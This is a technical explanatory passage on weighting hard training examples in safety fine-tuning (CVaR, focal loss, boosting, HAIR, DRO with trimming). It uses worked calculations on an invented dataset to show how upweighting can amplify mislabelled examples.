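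The objective is largest when the highest losses get as much weight as the cap allows, which makes it the average loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the cap is 1% per example, ten times the weight each would get under equal weighting. The worst 100 examples again receive all the weight, including 20% for the mislabelled ones. The CVaR is 2.0, compared with an average loss of 0.29 over the whole dataset.

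An equivalent form, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, use, is easier to compute:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(\ell_i(\theta)-\eta,\,0\big)\right\}.$$

Here $\eta$ acts as a threshold. Examples with a loss below it get zero weight, and those above it all get the same weight. In the invented dataset, any threshold between 0.1 and 1.5 gives the minimum of 2.0. In practice, a training program finds a new threshold for each batch, so the procedure closely resembles hard-example mining.

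### Weights that rise smoothly with the loss

Focal loss keeps every example but shrinks the contribution of the easy ones. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, multiply the ordinary loss by a power of the model's error:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p.$$

At $\gamma = 0$, the focal loss is the ordinary loss. At $\gamma = 2$, the factor $(1-p)^2$ is 0.009 for an easy example, 0.60 for a hard valid one and 0.96 for a mislabelled one. The factor never exceeds 1. The mislabelled examples receive about 25% of the total weight and the hard valid ones 64%.

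Those figures treat the factor as a fixed weight. Lin and colleagues also let the gradient pass through the factor, which adds a term that is largest, relative to the factor, on easy examples. With this term, the mislabelled share of the effective weight is about 16%.

"Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" found that $\gamma = 2$ worked best and that values from 0.5 to 5 were workable. Focal loss reached an average precision of 36.0, against 32.8 for the best version of hard-example mining tested. However, the task involved an enormous number of easy background regions. The paper also notes that a robust loss reduces the influence of outliers, while focal loss does the opposite.

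The loss summed over a long target response can be so large that $p$ is near zero and the factor is near 1, however well the model predicts each token. A developer therefore has to apply the factor token by token, or only to the opening tokens.

Exponential weights have no upper limit. The rule is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\eta \ell_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\eta \ell_j}},$$

where $\eta$ now sets how sharply the weights respond to the loss, and $1/\eta$ is the temperature. The formula follows from a softer version of the CVaR problem. In place of a hard cap, the maximisation over $w$ subtracts a penalty for departing from equal weights:

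$$\max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \ell_i - \frac{1}{\eta}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log (N w_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1.$$

Setting the derivative for each $w_i$ to zero gives $\log w_i = \eta\ell_i + \text{constant}$, which is the exponential rule.

With $\eta = 1$, an easy example has an unnormalised weight of 1.1, a hard valid one 4.5 and a mislabelled one 54.6. The 20 mislabelled examples together get about 45% of the total weight, three times the 15% that goes to the 80 hard valid examples the developer wanted to help.

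### Weights from recorded mistakes

Just Train Twice, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, uses the loss only to train an ordinary first model. It then works from a list of that model's mistakes:

1. Train the first model with equal weights, and stop early.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong. Call this error set $E$.
3. Build a new dataset with $\lambda$ copies of each example in $E$ and one copy of every other example.
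4. Train a final model on the new dataset in the ordinary way.

If the first model gets the 80 hard valid and 20 mislabelled examples wrong and $\lambda$ is 10, the new dataset has 1,900 entries. The mislabelled examples account for 200 of them, or 10.5%. A higher $\lambda$ raises this share, but only up to 20%, because the hard valid examples get the same number of copies. Liu and colleagues chose a $\lambda$ of 6 for two text datasets and of 50 and 100 for two image datasets, which would give shares of 8%, 17% and 18% here.

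Early stopping in step 1 matters because a model that trains for too long fits every example and leaves the error set empty. Along the way, it may learn the valid examples before it memorises the wrong labels. If it had learned 60 of the 80 valid examples, half of the remaining error set would be mislabelled. Liu and colleagues varied the length of step 1 on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The final model did well when step 1 lasted 40 to 60 epochs and worse when it was shorter or longer.

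Upweighting mistakes can help even when the list of mistakes is crude. Waterbirds over land were 1.2% of the training images and 19% of the error set, so most of the upweighted images came from other groups. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. For safety data, a developer would also have to decide what counts as a mistake, such as a prompt with a harmful rate above some threshold. Gupta and colleagues made a similar one-time selection when they trained only on the harder half of their eligible prompts.

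AdaBoost repeats the search for mistakes and carries the old weights forward. It starts with $w_i^{(1)} = 1/N$ and does the following in each round $t$:

1. Train a simple classifier on the data with weights $w^{(t)}$.
2. Add up the weights of the examples it misses. This sum is the weighted error $\varepsilon_t$.
3. Set $b_t = \tfrac12\log\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}$, which is also the classifier's vote in the final ensemble.
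4. Multiply the weight of each missed example by $e^{b_t}$ and that of each correct one by $e^{-b_t}$.
5. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe AdaBoost as an exponential weighting scheme. Working through steps 3 to 5 gives a simpler form:

$$w_i^{(t+1)} = w_i^{(t)} \times \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{2\varepsilon_t} & \text{if the classifier missed example } i,\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon_t)} & \text{if it got example } i \text{ right.}\end{cases}$$

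If the weighted error is 0.2 in every round, each round multiplies a missed example's share of the weight by 2.5 and a correctly classified example's share by 0.625. In a set of 1,000 examples, one that every classifier misses might start with 0.1% of the weight. Over six rounds, its share would grow to 0.25%, 0.6%, 1.6%, 3.9%, 9.8% and finally 24.4%.

The weight cannot keep growing at that rate. If a seventh classifier also missed the example, its weighted error would be at least 0.244, so the multiplier would be at most about 2. After any update, the examples that the latest classifier missed account for exactly half of the total weight, so a single example can reach at most 50%.

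In the invented dataset, the first classifier misses the 80 hard valid examples and the 20 mislabelled ones, an error of 0.1. The update then gives the mislabelled examples 10% of the total weight, the same share that Just Train Twice would give them with a factor of 9. If the second classifier misses the mislabelled examples and 20 of the hard valid ones, the mislabelled share rises to 25%. If the third misses only the mislabelled examples, their share reaches 50%.

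AdaBoost was designed to combine the votes of many simple classifiers, each trained with different example weights. A developer who fine-tunes one language model in rounds would use only AdaBoost's weight update. Without the final vote, the last set of weights would matter much more.

### HAIR, a safety method from 2025

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply hardness weights directly to safety training in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*. Their method is DR-IRL, originally called HAIR. They took 1,000 harmful instructions in each of seven categories and had the language model write a refusal to each one, with brief reasoning. They then used these refusals to train a reward model for each category to score responses.

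The last stage is reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the language model generates a group of responses, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. HAIR multiplies this update by a coefficient $\kappa$, the product of one factor for the prompt and another for its category.

To get the prompt's part, HAIR splits the reference refusal and the model's current response into short sentences. It matches each sentence of the refusal with the most similar sentence of the response and averages the cosine similarities. If $\delta_i$ is 1 minus that average, and $\bar\delta$ is the mean of $\delta_i$ over the category, then

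$$\kappa^{D}_i = \frac{\sigma(\delta_i)}{\sigma(\bar\delta)}.$$

The category's part, $\kappa^M$, depends on how much higher the reward model scores the refusals than the current responses. It is a ratio of two averages of this gap, each passed through $\sigma$, and one of them leaves out extreme values. Every prompt in the category gets the same $\kappa^M$, so it does not change their relative weights.

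The similarities normally lie between 0 and 1, and over that range $\sigma(\delta)$ rises only from 0.50 to 0.73. The hardest prompt in a category therefore gets at most 1.46 times the weight of the easiest. If the hard valid and mislabelled examples in the invented dataset are all at $\delta = 1$ and the easy ones at $\delta = 0$, the mislabelled examples' share of the total weight rises from 2% to 2.8%.

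Cheng and colleagues are inconsistent about which examples they upweight. They say that a larger $\kappa^D$ indicates an easier sample, but also that the scaling concentrates training on the most challenging cases. Their formula gives an example more weight as the model's response becomes less like the refusal. A high weight usually indicates a hard example, but it can also indicate a harmless question that someone wrongly paired with a refusal.

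On StrongReject, a benchmark of jailbreak resistance with scores from 0 to 1, adding the coefficients raised the score from 0.89 to 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.60 to 0.88 for Qwen-2-7B. The second gain is surprisingly large for weights that vary so little within a category. Some of it may come from the part of the weights shared across a category, since multiplying every update in a category acts much like changing the learning rate. Random variation between training runs may also contribute.

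### Bounded weights and compounding weights

The table compares the rules on the invented dataset. The last column gives the mislabelled share after the model has learned the 80 hard valid examples, when their loss has fallen to 0.1 and the mislabelled examples still have a loss of 4.0.

| Rule | Easy | Hard and valid | Mislabelled | Mislabelled, after the 80 are learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 90% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
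| HAIR, widest possible range within a category | 86% | 11.2% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| AdaBoost, one round | 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% (after another round) |
| Just Train Twice, factor 10 | 47.4% | 42.1% | 10.5% | 10.5% (fixed) |
| Hard-example mining, top 100 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 10.8% | 63.8% | 25.5% | 68% |
| Exponential weights, $\eta = 1$ | 40.7% | 14.7% | 44.7% | 50% |

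Exponential weights do worst at the start because they are unbounded. A mislabelled example gets 12 times the weight of a hard valid one, and this ratio would keep growing if its loss rose further. Under focal loss the ratio is only 1.6, since both examples' factors are close to their maximum of 1. CVaR, hard-example mining and Just Train Twice give all their selected examples the same weight, so the mislabelled ones get, in total, exactly a quarter of the weight of the valid ones.

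However, bounding the factor applied to each example does not bound the mislabelled examples' share of the total weight. Focal loss divides the weight of an easy example by about 110, so once the valid examples are easy too, the mislabelled ones hold most of the weight. CVaR does limit their share. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the 20 mislabelled examples can hold at most 20% of the weight, regardless of what the model has learned.

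A separate danger is that weights can compound over rounds. Exponential weights compound if a program multiplies the old weights by $e^{\eta\ell}$ each round, which effectively adds up the losses from all rounds. They do not compound if the program recomputes them from the current loss. In the invented dataset, two rounds of multiplication with unchanged losses raise the mislabelled share from 45% to 96%. AdaBoost also compounds weights, but it counts only whether each example was classified correctly, so in one round an example with an enormous loss gains no more weight than one that was narrowly misclassified.

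These shares understate the influence of the wrong labels, because examples with higher loss also have larger gradients. For a single yes-or-no decision, the gradient with respect to the model's output has size $1-p$. The mislabelled 2% of examples contribute about 12% of the summed gradient sizes even with equal weights, and about 74% with exponential weights.

### Choosing the settings

A cap on weights is the simplest protection. If no example can have more than $c$ times the average weight and a fraction $\nu$ of the labels are wrong, the examples with wrong labels hold at most $c\nu$ of the total weight. A developer whose audit suggests that 5% of the labels are wrong, and who wants to keep their share at or below 10%, would set $c$ to 2. The cap also limits the weight of rare valid examples. In a dataset of 1,000, the only request in verse would appear in about 3% of batches of 32 under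 uniform sampling, in up to about 6% with a cap of 2, and in up to about 28% with a cap of 10.

Capping the loss can also help hard valid examples. If the exponential rule treats every loss above 1.5 as 1.5, the mislabelled share in the invented dataset falls from 45% to 6%, and the hard valid share rises from 15% to 25%.

A high temperature (a low $\eta$) is the safer starting point. At $\eta = 0.5$, the mislabelled examples hold 12% of the weight and the hard valid ones 13%. Doubling $\eta$ to 1 nearly quadruples the mislabelled share but adds little more than one percentage point to the valid one, and at $\eta = 2$ the mislabelled share is 96%. Without a cap, no value of $\eta$ gives the valid examples more than about 15%. The right value also depends on whether the program averages or sums the loss over tokens, since a setting that suits per-token averages will be far too sharp for sums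 over 200 tokens.

Frequently recomputing the weights keeps them matched to what the model still gets wrong, but it can make the training target unstable. Liu and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds by updating the error set during the final training. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs, 72.1% every 20, 86.8% every 30, and 88.6% every 50. They retuned the other settings for each interval, so a poor learning rate is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy with frequent updates. But they trained for up to 300 epochs on a single image dataset, and safety fine-tuning is far shorter.

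For short runs, computing the weights once is probably enough. If the weights are based on harmful rates, it may also be the only practical option, because every update requires sampling all the rollouts again. But solved examples then keep their extra weight. Developers who do recompute the weights can start from equal weights each time so that the increases don't compound.

The last choice is whether to multiply each example's loss by its weight or to change how often the example is sampled. Multiplying is convenient when weights change at every step, and it allows fractional weights. Resampling suits weights that stay fixed, as in Just Train Twice, and uses less computation on easy examples. Focal loss, which multiplies, still computes a full gradient for an easy example and then shrinks it by, for example, 99%.

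Common training settings can also undo a loss weight. Many training programs shrink any batch gradient above a set size, so an example with ten times the weight may have much less than ten times the effect. Using ten separate copies of the example instead mostly avoids this. Rescaling the weights within each batch would restore easy examples to full weight whenever a batch contains nothing else, which is true of 43% of random batches of eight in the invented dataset.

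A developer needs a validation set with hard cases and trustworthy labels to choose among these settings. When Liu and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice on Waterbirds for average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 62.5%, below the 72.6% from ordinary training. Tuning for worst-group accuracy gave 86.7%. A small set of 119 labelled images worked as well as the full validation set, but half that number gave only 76%.

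## Whether repeated upweighting reaches broad coverage or settles on outliers

A developer who keeps recomputing the weights hopes that the model will learn one kind of failure after another, with the weight shifting each time to the failures that remain. This happens if every upweighted example has a correct target and the model can fit it along with the rest of the data. In the invented dataset of 1,000 examples, exponential weights with $\eta = 1$ initially give the 80 hard valid examples 14.7% of the total weight. Once training has lowered their loss from 1.5 to 0.1, their share drops to 4.1%, the same as for any 80 easy examples.

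Boosting has a formal guarantee of this kind. Long and Servedio (2009) restate it in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* before proving that noise breaks it. Suppose some weighted vote of the simple classifiers, with weights whose absolute values sum to 1, gets every training example right with a margin of at least $\gamma$. AdaBoost then classifies all $m$ examples correctly after a number of rounds proportional to $\log(m)/\gamma^2$. For 1,000 examples and a margin of 0.1, that is about 700 rounds, up to a constant factor. The guarantee covers only the training examples. Broad coverage also requires what the model learns from one request in verse to carry over to the next.

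### Examples that conflict with the rest

Suppose a dataset contains eleven questions about photographing weddings. Ten have helpful answers as targets, and one has a refusal because a keyword filter flagged the word "shoot". If the model cannot distinguish the eleven prompts, it gives them all the same probability $p$ of a helpful answer. Each correct example has a loss of $-\log p$, and the wrong one has a loss of $-\log(1-p)$. With equal weights, the total loss is lowest at $p = 10/11$, so the model refuses about 9% of the time.

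Exponential weights are proportional to $p^{-\eta}$ for a correct example and $(1-p)^{-\eta}$ for the wrong one. For any fixed weights, the best odds of a helpful answer equal the total weight of the correct examples divided by the weight of the wrong one. Training therefore comes to rest where

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 10\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = 10^{1/(1+\eta)}.$$

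At $\eta = 1$ the odds against refusal are about 3.2 to 1, so the model refuses 24% of the time. At $\eta = 3$ this rises to 36%. If the weights compound from round to round, the mislabeled example keeps gaining weight until its loss is no higher than the others', which happens at $p = 1/2$. One bad label in eleven then makes the model refuse half the time.

This calculation assumes small, frequent updates. If the developer retrains the model fully after each change of weights, the refusal rate at $\eta = 1$ alternates between 9% and 50% forever. The first model's loss on the wrong example is so high that this example gets as much weight as the ten correct ones together. The second model therefore refuses 50% of the time, so all eleven losses are equal and the weights return to their starting values. With $\eta$ above 1, the swings grow.

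A more capable model may find some detail that sets the mislabelled prompt apart, such as the name of the venue, and learn to refuse only that prompt. The prompt's loss and weight then fall, just as they would for a valid example, so a developer who watches only losses and weights can't distinguish memorizing the error from success.

### Random label noise defeats convex boosters

The wedding example leaves open whether a gentler weighting rule could avoid the problem. Long and Servedio answered this for a large family of boosting algorithms. Each algorithm in the family computes a score $F(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i(x)$ from fixed base classifiers $h_i$ and chooses the voting weights $\alpha_i$ to minimise

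$$\sum_{j} \phi\big(y_j F(x_j)\big),$$

where the label $y_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so that $z = y_jF(x_j)$ is positive when the vote is right. The function $\phi$ is a convex potential if it is convex, never increases, has a continuous slope that is negative at zero, and approaches zero as $z$ grows.

An example's weight is $-\phi'(z)$, the negative slope of the potential. AdaBoost uses $\phi(z) = e^{-z}$, so its weights have no upper limit. MadaBoost, a later variant, replaces the exponential with a straight line for $z \le 0$, so no weight exceeds 1. LogitBoost uses the logistic potential $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, which also keeps every weight below 1. The DPO loss has exactly this logistic form in the margin $m$. Some of these potentials with bounded weights were meant to fix AdaBoost's well-known trouble with noisy data.

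Long and Servedio proved that no convex potential makes boosting robust to label noise. They assumed the mildest kind of noise, in which each label flips independently with the same probability $\nu$, between 0 and 1/2. For any such $\nu$ and any convex potential, they constructed a dataset that the booster learns perfectly without noise but gets half wrong with it. Neither stopping after a fixed number of rounds nor limiting the total size of the voting weights prevents this failure, although with limited weights the error is only arbitrarily close to one half.

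The construction needs only two base classifiers, $h_1(x) = x_1$ and $h_2(x) = x_2$, and four points in the plane, all with the true label $+1$. One point is at $(1, 0)$, one at $(\gamma, 5\gamma)$ and two at $(\gamma, -\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is small. The sign of $x_1$ classifies them all correctly.

This example uses AdaBoost's potential, a noise rate of 10% and $\gamma = 0.05$. The three points near the origin have small coordinates, so the vote needs a large $\alpha_1$ to give them confident scores. For a single point, the best score under this noise would be $\tfrac12\log 9 \approx 1.1$. Reaching that score for the three points with $\alpha_1$ alone would require $\alpha_1 = 22$. But 10% of the copies of $(1,0)$ are labeled $-1$, and at $\alpha_1 = 22$ each would add $e^{22}$, about 3.6 billion, to the total potential. The booster therefore keeps $\alpha_1$ small.

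Raising $\alpha_2$ does not change the score of $(1,0)$, whose second coordinate is zero. It quickly raises the score of $(0.05, 0.25)$ and slowly lowers the scores of the two points at $(0.05, -0.05)$. The minimum is at $\alpha_1 \approx 1.27$ and $\alpha_2 \approx 2.01$.

| Point | Copies | Score | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.27 | right |
| (0.05, 0.25) | 1 | 0.57 | right |
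| (0.05, −0.05) | 2 | −0.04 | wrong |

The booster gets two answers slightly wrong to avoid a few very large losses. This failure occurs only when the geometry of the data suits the noise rate and the potential. With $\gamma = 0.08$ instead of 0.05, the same booster classifies all four points correctly. The theorem shows that a bad dataset exists for every convex potential, but not how common such datasets are.

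### Flexible models and other exceptions

A model that could score each point separately would give every point its best score of 1.1 and make no mistakes despite the noise, so the restriction to a weighted vote matters. In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) attribute the failure to this class of models, linear separators, rather than to the loss or the algorithm. An earlier version of the work, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), presents a convex booster that fails on Long and Servedio's data when it builds a linear separator, but learns the best possible predictor at any noise level when it builds models from several other classes.

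Long and Servedio had pointed to boosters outside the family they studied that tolerate this noise. These boosters build a branching program, which sends each example through a series of tests. When trained on the noisy labels, they reach an accuracy as close as desired to $1-\nu$, measured against the correct labels. No booster that treats its base classifiers as black boxes can guarantee higher accuracy.

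The unhinged loss, $1 - z$, is another exception. It is convex but falls below zero, so it isn't a convex potential. Its slope is $-1$ everywhere, so every example always has the same weight, including those the model gets wrong. Random flips therefore shrink the average gradient by a factor of $1 - 2\nu$ without changing its direction. This makes the loss tolerant of noise, but *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) found that minimising it can yield a classifier no better than guessing, even on simple data that a straight line separates.

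A language model is far more flexible than a vote over two coordinates, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Its flexibility creates a different risk, which is that it can memorise wrong targets. In Long and Servedio's setting, no model can fit every label because the same point occurs with both labels, but most prompts in a safety dataset occur only once. The errors are also more harmful than independent label flips. For example, a keyword filter that flags "shoot" makes the same mistake on every prompt about how to shoot a wedding, and a model can learn that mistake as a general rule.

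### Worst-case weights and outliers

DRO has a similar weakness, and its objective makes the reason plain. In a general form, it minimises

$$\max_{q\,:\,\mathrm{TV}(q,p)\le\epsilon} L(q,\theta),$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training data, $L(q,\theta)$ is the average loss under another distribution $q$, and the total variation distance TV is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020), in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*, observe that the worst $q$ typically pushes outlying points even further out. If the loss has no upper limit, the maximum is infinite for every model.

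Reweighting rules such as CVaR can't move training examples, but giving outliers more weight has much the same effect on training. Using such a rule to protect against a change in the test data means treating the most extreme training examples, some of which are only mistakes, as a preview of that change.

Zhu and colleagues propose restricting the maximum to well-behaved distributions. For estimating an average, a distribution is well-behaved if removing any small fraction of the data barely moves the average. Removing the 20 mislabelled examples from the invented dataset cuts its average loss from 0.29 to 0.21, so it does poorly on this test. With the restriction, DRO resists outliers, and in the limit of unlimited data no other estimator has a better worst case. The restriction also rules out rare but valid examples if their losses are extreme enough, because it depends only on how far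 a point lies from the others.

In 2021, Zhai and colleagues tested whether outliers made DRO perform badly. They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples and four overlapping groups by race and sex. They trained a small neural network in three ways: with ordinary training, with CVaR, which caps each example's weight, and with $\chi^2$-DRO, which instead limits the mean squared departure from equal weights. Both DRO methods were less accurate than ordinary training, and their test accuracy jumped from epoch to epoch. Their losses fell steadily, so the optimiser was working properly.

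The group then made a cleaner training set. They trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this with a fresh model each time until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both DRO methods became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned set, ordinary training did only slightly worse, but DRO became unstable again and much less accurate.

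The flipped labels are better evidence than the removed examples, because they were certainly wrong. The removed examples may have been accurate records of people whose behaviour was hard to predict. Ordinary training reached only 69% accuracy on COMPAS, so the data contain many such people. Removing the fifth of examples with the highest loss would make nearly any dataset easier for a method that concentrates on high losses.

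### Discarding the highest losses first

The remedy in DORO is to trim before reweighting. For each batch of $n$ examples, the CVaR version works as follows:

1. Compute the losses and sort them from highest to lowest.
2. Discard the top $k = \lfloor \epsilon n \rfloor$, where $\epsilon$ is the developer's estimate of the fraction of outliers and the brackets mean rounding down.
3. Take one training step to lower the CVaR of the other $n-k$ examples, the average loss of their worst fraction $\alpha$.

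An example left out of one update can be used again in a later epoch if its loss has fallen. DORO therefore doesn't require the repeated retraining or permanent removals used in the COMPAS experiment.

Every mislabelled example in the invented dataset has a higher loss than every valid one, so the right $\epsilon$ separates the two perfectly. The table shows the rule applied to all 1,000 examples at once, with $\alpha = 0.1$.

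| Discarded | Mislabelled left | Hard and valid left | Mislabelled share of weight | Hard and valid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20 | 80 | 20% | 80% |
| 1% | 10 | 80 | 10% | 81% |
| 2% | 0 | 80 | 0% | 82% |
| 5% | 0 | 50 | 0% | 53% |

Discarding too few examples leaves some outliers that upweighting can settle on, but discarding too many can keep the rarest valid cases out of training. The 30 valid examples that the 5% setting drops contribute no gradient, so their loss falls only if the model learns what it needs from the other 50. If the 30 include the only requests in verse, the loss on those requests may stay high, and the rule will keep dropping them.

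Small batches cause another problem. At $\epsilon = 0.02$ and a batch of 32, $\lfloor 0.64 \rfloor$ is zero, so the rule never discards anything. With a batch of 50, it discards exactly one example, but about 36% of such batches contain no mislabelled examples, so a valid one is lost, and about 26% contain two or more, so at least one mislabelled example remains. A developer with small batches could instead set the cutoff from the losses of the last thousand examples.

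Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS and two larger datasets, CelebA and CivilComments-Wilds. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair in 162,770 photographs of faces. The CivilComments-Wilds task was to recognise toxic comments in a set of 269,038 online comments, which makes it the closest of the three to safety data. The table gives percentage accuracy in the worst group, with 95% confidence intervals.

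| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments-Wilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
| $\chi^2$-DRO | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| $\chi^2$-DRO with trimming | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

Trimming improved the worst group in all six comparisons, though several intervals overlap. On the comments, untrimmed CVaR did no better than equal weights and lowered average accuracy from 92.0% to 89.1%. A developer who tried only untrimmed CVaR there would have concluded that upweighting hard examples didn't help.

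These figures overstate every method's accuracy, because the researchers kept the best checkpoint from each run, using group labels in the validation set to choose it. They found no satisfactory way to choose without those labels, and the choice matters a great deal when accuracy varies widely between epochs. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs was 8.6 percentage points with equal weights, 21.5 with CVaR and 16.8 with trimmed CVaR. Trimming therefore removed only part of the instability, and outliers may not be its only cause.

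Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was highest when DORO discarded 0.5% of each batch, and it fell when DORO discarded more. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the labels are wrong, but they did not check. The best $\alpha$ was 0.25, which caps each weight at four times the average. The smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of the data, and setting $\alpha$ to match it would raise the cap to about 125 times the average.

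### Guarantees and their assumptions

The theory behind DORO bounds the damage from outliers. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data is arbitrary and the loss on the clean data has a bounded second moment, the model that minimises the trimmed objective has a CVaR on clean data that exceeds the best possible by at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Zhai and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate in general. Because the bound scales with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, cutting the wrong labels from 2% to 0.5% only halves it.

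However, the guarantee covers only the exact minimiser. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) points out that the batch procedure has no error bound, so nobody knows whether it comes close to that minimiser.

Later work mostly uses Wasserstein DRO, in which the worst case may shift every data point, up to an average distance $\rho$. In *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023) also allow a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data to be arbitrary outliers. They measure the distance between two datasets after leaving out the fraction that is hardest to match, and they consider only distributions with bounded covariance. If the best model's loss changes at a bounded rate as the data move, the excess loss is at most proportional to $\rho + \sqrt{d\epsilon}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions.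 With 384 dimensions, a common size for small text embeddings, the second term is about 20 times what it would be in one dimension. They also show that the bound improves when the loss depends on only a few combinations of the features.

Li and colleagues object that this formulation handles outliers in the test data better than outliers in the training data. They prove that as $\rho$ shrinks to zero, it turns into a variant of CVaR and gives its weight to the largest losses, which they call the opposite of robust estimation. Their own method treats the shift at test time as a penalty on the size of the model's parameters, and separately handles corrupted training data by replacing the ordinary average in each gradient step with one that outliers can't move far. The error is again proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, but without the factor for dimension, and the algorithm provably reaches it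 in reasonable time.

That proof covers linear models with convex losses of bounded slope. It also requires a number of examples roughly proportional to $d/\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\epsilon$ is the fraction of corrupted data. For a linear classifier on 4,096 internal features of a language model, with 2% of the data corrupted, that is about 200,000 examples before constants and logarithms. Many safety datasets have only a few thousand. Fine-tuning the language model itself is far from meeting the theory's assumptions.

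Researchers have repeatedly returned to the simpler idea of leaving out data that fits poorly. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, add a filter for poorly fitting observations to a Bayesian form of DRO. Gao and colleagues drop the hardest preference pairs for a different reason, which is that the model lacks the capacity to learn them.

### When the weights stop mattering

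A different worry is that the weights may have hardly any effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Byrd and Lipton found that example weights influenced neural networks early in training, but that this influence faded over successive epochs. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not restore it.

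The logistic loss shows why. For a large margin $m$, the gradient factor $\sigma(-m)$ is close to $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}.$$

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by $\log 10 \approx 2.3$. This is a big difference when most margins are around 2. If the model can fit every example, though, the margins keep growing as training continues, and at a margin of 20 the extra 2.3 hardly changes the solution. In a linear model the margins grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the effect of the weight takes a long time to disappear.

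*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) proves that, for linear models and very wide networks under certain conditions, reweighting the training examples produces nearly the same model as weighting them equally. The proof covers DRO and other methods that change the weights during training. Adding a little regularisation does not prevent this if the model still fits nearly all of the training data.

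The weights probably still matter at the end of safety fine-tuning when it consists of a single epoch with low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices that the developer trains while leaving the original parameters alone. This is an inference, because there appears to be no direct test. The adapters typically have millions of parameters, enough to memorise a thousand examples, so the short run is a more likely reason than limited capacity. The harder half of Gupta and colleagues' eligible prompts for the 8B model is 1,194 prompts, or 37 steps at an assumed batch size of 32. Margins have little time to grow in 37 steps, so the weights should still have an effect. The standard runs of Kumar and colleagues use five epochs of DPO, which comes closer to the point where that effect would fade.

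The number of epochs is only the average number of times the model sees each example. If a developer gives an example ten times the usual sampling weight, the model sees it about ten times while it sees most of the others once. The model can therefore memorise the most heavily weighted examples first, including any wrong labels among them. Once the model has fitted the whole dataset, equal weights offer little protection either, because it has memorised the wrong labels too.

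A developer can easily measure how the effect of upweighting fades by training twice from the same starting point, once with the weights and once without, and comparing the two models on held-out prompts after each epoch. If the difference shrinks towards zero, more upweighting will not improve coverage, but a shorter run or stronger regularisation might.

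## Weighting groups of examples instead of single ones

A developer can also sort the training examples into groups, such as categories of harm, and give every example in a group the same weight. The groups with the highest average loss get the most weight. A mislabelled example can't gain weight by itself, because its loss affects its weight only through the group's average.

### Uneven protection across harm categories

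Harm categories are an obvious choice of group because safety training improves responses in some far more than in others. Tran and colleagues measured this by testing a 7-billion-parameter model on 4,488 harmful prompts in 16 categories, before and after safety training with SACPO, a method that applies DPO first for helpfulness and then for safety. The table gives the percentage of responses that MD-Judge rated safe in the five categories where that percentage was lowest before training.

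| Category | Before | After SACPO |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy infringement | 22.8 | 94.1 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | 23.5 | 95.6 |
| Illegal activities | 27.4 | 92.8 |
| Security threats | 29.4 | 88.2 |
| Adult content | 29.9 | 55.9 |

The average over all 16 categories after training was about 92%, which hides the failure on adult content. Part of the gap may come from how strictly MD-Judge treats sexual material, since Llama Guard 3 rated 78.9% of the same model's responses to these prompts as safe. But that was still almost 14 points below the next lowest of Llama Guard 3's 16 category scores.

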